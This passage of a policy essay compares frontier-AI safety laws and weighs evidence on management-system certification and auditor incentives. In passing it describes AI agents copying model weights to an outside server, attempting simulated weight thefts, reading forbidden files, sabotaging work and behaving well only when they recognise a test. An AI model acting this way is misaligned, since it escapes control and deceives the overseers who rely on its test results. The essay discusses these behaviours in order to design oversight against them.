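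The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Both states considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators, then dropped the idea. According to CSIS, early versions of RAISE included such a requirement, which met fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept a binding requirement in its Senate Bill 315, the strictest of the three on this point.

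### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

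Those four duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is free to read, unlike EN 18286, which standards bodies sell.

A developer following the code's safety and security chapter writes a framework covering four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. In a simplified example, a model is in tier 1 if it can explain published virology, tier 2 if it can help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and tier 3 if it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer must include at least one tier that its model has not reached.

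It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer should not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The chapter also asks for:

- a security goal that specifies which attackers, including insiders, the developer's defenses should be able to stop
- a forecast of when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far
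- independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators
- reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm

The code treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident that must be reported within five days, so European authorities would learn about the agent that copied itself to an outside server, even if nobody was hurt.

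The forecast is a useful addition because none of the process standards calls for one. If the developer in the example expects a tier 3 model by next March, it can hire biologists and improve its security in the autumn. Without a forecast, it may discover the problem only after the model is trained and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

Developers still define their own tiers, as they do in California, but the code specifies which risks to cover. The Commission's AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, and it can disagree with the developer's judgment.

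Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Although Meta refused to sign, it must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €150 million.

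### Why the code carries less legal weight than a standard

Article 55 lets a provider "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission can still find that a provider broke the law even if it followed the code, but when setting a fine it must take into account the commitments the provider made by signing.

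Suppose a developer that has signed the code puts its model in tier 2 for biological weapons after a test in which 40 novices failed to complete a laboratory task. The Commission may object that the novices had two days, while a real attacker would have months. The developer cannot reply that its result is presumed correct under the code. If a cited standard had prescribed a two-day test and covered the relevant legal duty, the developer would be in a much stronger position, even if the test was poor.

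There is good reason to delay a standard, because methods for testing frontier models change quickly, and a weak test that gave developers a presumption of conformity would protect those that most needed challenging. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested a standard. The code of practice already gives providers something to follow, and the European standards committee has yet to finish its overdue work on high-risk systems.

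EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation. At that pace, a standard requested in January 2027 would be cited around mid-2030, and by then the committee would be standardising tests for models that nobody has yet built.

### The FRONTIER Act

A proposed US federal law would add stronger outside checks and replace much of what the states have done. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

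The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 almost word for word, with the same 50 people and $1 billion. It has three levels of duty:

| Level | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each released model; report incidents within 72 hours |
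| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Publish and follow a framework; register; yearly audit; report on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. That could become a problem if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power.

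Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents. The developer would have to report the agent that copied the weights even if no one was injured.

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially followed its own framework. This resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and the auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety. The licensed verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

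If the developer's framework allows research agents to miss up to 10% of simulated alarms, the auditor checks that they stayed within that limit. The verifier can report that the limit itself is too high. It must report at least every six months and has access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Its work covers internal use.

Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a performance requirement, but it is a strange one because it allows a more useful model to pose more danger. Suppose a verifier expects a model to save 500 lives a year through medical research, and estimates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that it will help an attacker kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so the model passes. The definition doesn't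 require the developer to install a cheap filter, even if it would halve that risk.

The estimates will be very uncertain. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to 1,000 lives and the same model fails. No verifier can reliably tell those two probabilities apart today, so its judgment will depend heavily on its methods. The bill has each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate before granting a licence.

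The verifier has limited power. The bill penalises a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. It does not directly penalise a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. The duty to hire a verifier also begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one that can take on clients, so if nobody qualifies, the largest developers will have only an auditor.

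Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main punishment for careless verification. The bill gives developers no such immunity and does not make a favorable report a defense.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Anyone bound by an order who violated it could be fined up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, imprisoned for ten years.

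This power is a substantial change from the June draft, which relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, according to *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Institute for Law & AI said that the draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with stronger federal powers and narrower limits on state law would be an excellent first step. The July bill still requires no approval before release, but it would let the government stop the research agents in an emergency.

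The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that used to be the US AI Safety Institute. It has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The wider system of early government access that a White House order created in June 2026 is also voluntary.

The June draft would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive noted that verifiers would have reported their audits to the center. The July bill does not mention CAISI and gives these powers to the new Under Secretary. CAISI could still matter, because the bill requires the Secretary to apply any relevant published methods before making the formal finding that supports a final emergency order, and CAISI is the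 obvious body to write those methods.

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, external audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California could argue from the word "new" that its existing law survives, although the sponsors plainly intend otherwise. States could still apply general laws, such as negligence, and protect children.

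The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July clause covers a narrower set of subjects but has no end date. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, defends the bill as a uniform alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

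For the largest developers, the trade looks favourable to safety, since they would face a verifier that California and New York don't require. The risk is that the federal rules turn out to be weak, or that an administration later chooses not to enforce them. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but states could not add new duties of their own.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and that it was still in committee in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August a cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing models. He was responding to the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. If Congress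 does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The laws beside the process standards

| | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST AI RMF | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The organisation sets its own | The developer sets its own for disasters defined in law | The developer sets tiers for named risks; the Commission can challenge them | The developer sets its own, subject to federal minimum requirements |
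| Tests | ISO names no danger to test for; NIST suggests tests for weapons and cyberattacks | The developer chooses and describes them | Evaluations of systemic risks, with detail in the code | The developer's tests, with a verifier's review for the largest |
| Internal use | Only if the organisation includes it | In the framework, with regular summaries to the state | The code covers risks during development and use | In the framework, with regular federal reports and a verifier's review for the largest |
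| Outside checks | Optional certification for ISO; none for NIST | Optional, with disclosure | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can test models | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of an ISO certificate | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

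The laws improve on the standards most clearly in how they treat internal use and in their penalties. Like the ISO and NIST standards, they leave the choice of threshold largely to the company.

### A developer can rewrite its framework

Critics of this approach object that a promise has little value if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

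Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

The first argument has some force. If one developer out of five paused, dangerous models might be delayed by only a few weeks, and that developer would lose its influence over how the others behave. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the pledge companies made in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. If competition makes such promises impossible to keep, that is a reason to pass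 a law that stops every developer at the same point, which neither SB 53 nor the code does.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that satisfies the law, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one. A developer can therefore put its most demanding promises in a document that the attorney general cannot enforce.

The law would not have done much either if the promise had been in the compliance framework. In the example of the research agents, an executive raised the limit on successful simulated weight thefts from 20% to 30% after an agent reached 26%. Under SB 53, the developer would have to publish the new limit and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and employees could then criticise the change, which they could not do if it were recorded only in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit file. But the attorney general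 could not reject the new limit on the grounds that the reasons were bad. If the agents had kept running after the 26% result while the 20% limit still applied, the attorney general could sue over that period.

In Europe, the developer would have to give the AI Office its revised framework. The revision would not change the developer's duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could challenge the 30% limit itself. The FRONTIER Act would also require a published justification within 30 days. For the largest developers, it would add a verifier. If the verifier concluded that the safeguards were no longer good enough, it would have seven days to tell the government.

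## Whether certification changes what organisations do

None of the laws on frontier models requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but certification might still make a catastrophe less likely. A developer that already names who is responsible for each risk, records what goes wrong and gives auditors access should find it easier to follow a strict law later. Any such benefit depends on whether certification changes how companies work. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so most of the evidence comes from older standards for managing pollution, quality and workplace safety.

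### Selection and treatment

Suppose a certified factory has 30 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and an uncertified one has 40. Certification may have prevented ten injuries, which researchers call a treatment effect. Or the certified factory may already have been safer and applied because it knew it would pass, which is a selection effect.

A buyer choosing between the two factories may not care whether certification caused the difference, since the certified one is safer either way. But a government that wants fewer injuries should care a great deal, because if selection explains the whole difference, persuading the second factory to get certified would leave its injuries at 40.

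Researchers try to separate the two effects by comparing certified firms with similar uncertified ones, preferably both before and after certification. But firms choose whether to apply, so the two groups may differ in ways the data don't show, such as how much a plant manager worries about safety.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, dates from 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets out how an organisation should manage its work. A certified factory must commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

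*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American facilities that release air pollution, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking air pollution rules. To deal with selection, it first modelled which facilities would get certified, using their past violations, inspections, size and other facts, then estimated the effect of certification.

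They estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months over the two years. This is a large effect, since the average facility was out of compliance for 2.7 months, but the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range runs from about a week to almost three and a half months.

The estimate depends partly on the assumption that the amount a facility pollutes affects its compliance only by influencing whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that American air law mostly regulates equipment and reporting, not the amount of pollution. They got similar results without the assumption, but those results rely more heavily on the statistical form of their model.

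For the same reason, a facility can comply with the law without polluting less. The two researchers examined pollution separately in *Covenants with weak swords*, which used data on over 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies from 2005 to 2015 that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters may get certified to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections. An average across all certified firms would then mix these polluters with firms that wanted to improve.

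In April 2026 ISO (2026) publicised preliminary research on 83 countries, in which a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This adds little evidence that certification changes what organisations do, because a country that moves from steel to software may gain certificates and cut its emissions at the same time without one causing the other.

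### Injuries at work

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing workplace safety and the basis for today's ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' private records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. According to BSI, the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

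A larger Danish study found only the first effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Reportable accidents overall did not fall either.

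A further fall of 20% would have put the Danish adopters about 31% below the other workplaces. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 25% below, so an effect as large as the American one looks unlikely in Denmark. But Dyreborg and colleagues leave open the possibility that some workplaces became safer while preparing for certification. A workplace that fixes a saw guard to pass next year's audit has responded to the standard, even though the improvement comes before the certificate.

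Companies might also improve in ways that their standard does not target. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, looked for this in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, some of which had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters may have prevented some cuts and sprains but not the few accidents that cost the most, in which case a general management standard did little to prevent the worst outcomes.

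### Certificates without changed practice

An average effect also doesn't show how differently companies use the same standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that, in a 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann, firms that had invested little time or money in maintaining their ISO 14001 systems had environmental results no different from those of firms without the standard.

The recruitment firm now blocks any release that has not passed its age test, which changes what reaches customers. A competitor could write the same procedure a month before the audit, run the test only on the few releases it expects the auditor to ask about, and then abandon the procedure. It could still get an identical certificate, so employers could not use the certificates to tell the two firms apart.

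Aravind and Christmann's result shows that a certificate alone is a poor guide to how hard a company is trying. It does not prove that effort alone explains the difference in pollution, because firms that take a standard seriously might have cut pollution anyway.

A legal duty removes part of this problem, since companies cannot choose whether to join. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* examines data on just over 31,000 factories and finds that these laws measurably improved environmental performance.

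This is the closest parallel to writing a process standard into law, and it is encouraging. Factories that would never have sought a certificate still had to do the planning. However, the data came from plants' own reports to a public register of toxic releases, and a plant that has just promised to reduce its chemicals has a reason to underreport them. States that passed such laws may also have been stricter in other ways.

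### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit yearly audits, for which an auditor measures their pollution on three visits a year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not serve a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

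Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
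- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors tended to report pollution just under the limit, perhaps because a suspiciously clean plant would attract attention. Plants that reported what they paid had spent an average of 24,000 rupees on an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably made up numbers without taking measurements.

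The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

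The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether paying auditors centrally would work by itself. It might well fail, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe from the plant, and without repeat measurements nobody would know. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

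Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 have the same basic conflict of interest, because the client chooses them, pays them and can replace them next time. The 29% rate of falsified findings among pollution auditors in Gujarat may not apply to them, since they answer to accreditation bodies and a large certifier could lose far more than one client in a scandal. But it is easier for an AI auditor to be lenient. An AI auditor only has to accept a weak explanation for a generous limit, while the auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, which an engineer could expose by taking another sample ten days later.

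The annex on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 and SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result address parts of this problem, but an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client. The FRONTIER Act would also let the largest developers choose their own verifiers. Under a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, the government would assign the verifier, pay it from a charge on developers and send a second team to repeat some of its tests.

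### What is known about ISO/IEC 42001 itself

Outsiders struggle to find out even how many organisations hold the certificate. BSI (2026), which sells certification, said in April that only a small number did. By comparison, ISO counts more than 670,000 organisations using ISO 14001.

Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) explains why the public registers don't help much. Users of the international database can look up individual certificates but can't list them by certifier, so researchers can't find the total by browsing. Nine months after BSI announced its accreditation, none of 9,278 records in the British accreditation body's register mentioned ISO 42001. Tesseract Academy sells checks of suppliers' certificates, so it benefits from doubts about them, but anyone can repeat the search of the British register.

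CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, counts OpenAI among the certificate holders, though this is unclear from OpenAI's own pages. CEPA calls the standard AI's first global "trust mark" and says it reassures nervous corporate customers. A spokesman for Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing risk and protecting data. These remarks help explain why a company would want the certificate, but they don't show how many buyers insist on one, or whether Synthesia would have built a similar structure without it.

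To measure outcomes, a researcher would need to know when each company got its certificate and how often its AI caused harm before and after. Public registers don't supply the dates in a usable form. There is also no AI equivalent of the national injury data that made the American and Danish studies possible. Early comparisons could also make the standard look more effective than it is, because the first companies to seek a certificate may already have managed their AI well.

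### How certification might help indirectly

**Named responsibility.** ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide who is responsible for its AI risks. If a developer's research agents gain access to the model's weights, a regulator can then ask a particular executive who allowed it. Potoski and Prakash suggest that firms often break rules because they don't know the rules or are badly managed, and that a management system helps by directing attention to these causes. Their compliance results fit this explanation, but they say they have no direct evidence for it. The benefit also depends on the executive having enough authority that the chief executive can't easily overrule them.

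A developer that logs each time an agent tries to read forbidden files can notice that the attempts have doubled since the last update. Certification encourages such logs, but they stay inside the company. The injury studies relied on records that governments or insurers collected, and the study of ISO 14001 and legal compliance relied on regulators' files. Other developers and regulators will therefore learn little from a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 records unless a law gives someone outside the company access to them.

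Countries need years to build a supply of trained auditors. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000. Auditors for AI management systems are scarce even in rich countries. As of September 2026, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

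Demand for certificates gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people before any law requires them. Their training would help with a rule like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, but much less with judging whether a model can help someone make a virus. In Gujarat, trained auditors were available from the start, and many still misreported. When the incentives improved, the same firms could do honest work at once, which they could not have done without trained auditors.

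Providing ready-made material for laws is the benefit with the clearest support, because it has already happened. The drafters of EN 18286 adapted several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, and legislators in Texas and Montana could point to existing frameworks instead of writing their own. The study of toxic chemicals in 14 states also suggests that compulsory planning can change what companies do. For catastrophic risk, though, legislators started from frontier developers' own safety frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 contributed the general idea of a documented, auditable system, which they could have found in many other places.

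### How certification might do harm

A certificate can give false assurance. A customer may take it to mean that a model is safe, when the auditor never examined what the model can do. The Gujarat audits show that a formal system can mislead badly, and Aravind and Christmann's results show that this can happen without any false statements. However, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the safety certificate was, on average, a credible sign of a safer workplace, even apart from any improvement it caused.

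How informative an AI certificate is depends on what the user wants to know. It is probably a fair sign that a supplier keeps orderly records, but a government should not treat it as evidence about the risk of biological weapons.

Potoski and Prakash cite initial costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for ISO 14001, including the outside audit. All three plant managers they interviewed complained about the paperwork, and two large drug and medical companies had hired extra staff to handle it. The World Bank reports certification costs of up to $425,000 per firm in developing countries, though that figure covers standards in general.

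For a firm of 60 people, such sums could instead pay for an engineer to test the software. The money would matter little to a frontier developer, but it has few people who understand both dangerous biology and language models. If two of them spend six weeks preparing evidence for an auditor, the next model may get a shorter test. The cost is well established, but none of these studies measured whether paperwork displaced more useful safety work, so that harm is a reasonable guess.

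Governments have often rewarded certified or well-managed companies by inspecting them less. In 2001, Denmark exempted certified workplaces from the labour authority's initial inspection, which in practice left inspection to the certifiers unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*). American environmental agencies offered qualifying companies fewer inspections and lighter penalties (*Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, Issues in Science and Technology).

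This gives another possible reading of the later Danish accident study. If certified workplaces were still getting fewer inspections in those years, certification might have prevented some accidents while the reduction in inspections allowed about as many others. An unchanged accident rate would then mean that certifiers prevented about as many accidents as inspectors would have. That would be weak support for certification as an addition to the law, but reasonable support for using it as a cheaper substitute.

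About half the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's data were in states that shielded companies from some consequences of violations found in their own audits. Other things being equal, those facilities spent 6 percentage points more of their time out of compliance. The protection may have made companies careless, or it may have encouraged them to report violations that companies elsewhere kept quiet. States with many violators may also have been more likely to pass such laws. Potoski and Prakash included the laws only as a control and did not set out to explain the difference.

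For AI, the risk is greatest where a law gives companies a legal defense for following a process. Ohio did this for data breaches, and an early version of SB 813 would have done it for AI. A company with such a defense has less to lose from a weak limit if its records are in order. ISO/IEC 42001 does not currently give frontier developers general protection of this kind.

### From common harms to rare disasters

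A safety manager at a factory with 30 injuries a year can change a procedure and see within a couple of years whether the number falls. Catastrophes are too rare to test certification this way. If ten frontier developers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing one, they would together cause one every 100 years on average. If certification cut that risk by 20%, as it seemed to cut injuries in the American study, they would cause one every 125 years. Nobody could detect that difference without waiting for many catastrophes to happen.

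Incentives also differ. A factory has its own reasons to use the standard properly, because it loses money and experienced labour when a worker is injured. Most of the damage from an engineered pandemic would fall on people with no connection to the developer, and the developer's own losses would be limited to what it owns, however many people died.

Managers in Gujarat could deceive auditors by turning on their filters on the day of a visit. With AI, the system being managed may also change its own behaviour, since an agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. If it does, a management system that relies on test results has a fault that better record-keeping will not reveal.

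Some evidence does link certification to better performance. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers with the safety certificate and found improvements in safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger in firms whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. Several hundred AI agents that share code and computing systems fit that description well. But the study covers manufacturers' ordinary performance, and the firms chose to get certified, so the certificate may not explain the gains. The result is a reason to expect good management to matter more in complicated organisations, but it doesn't show that a certificate prevents their worst accidents.

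So the findings carry over best to ordinary failures that could come before a catastrophe, such as an untested update, a log that nobody reads, or an account that can open files it should not. These happen often enough to count. A management system that halved them would probably reduce the danger of a stolen or escaped model, though by an unknown amount. It would do little about a dangerous ability that the developer never thought to test for, or about a limit set too high from the start.

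Regulators could also measure those failures the way the engineers in Gujarat measured pollution. If a developer reports that its monitoring software caught 190 of 200 staged acts of sabotage, an independent team could repeat 40 of them without warning. If the software caught only 25 of the 40, the regulator would know that either the monitoring or the report was faulty, and could find out which before an agent attempted real sabotage.
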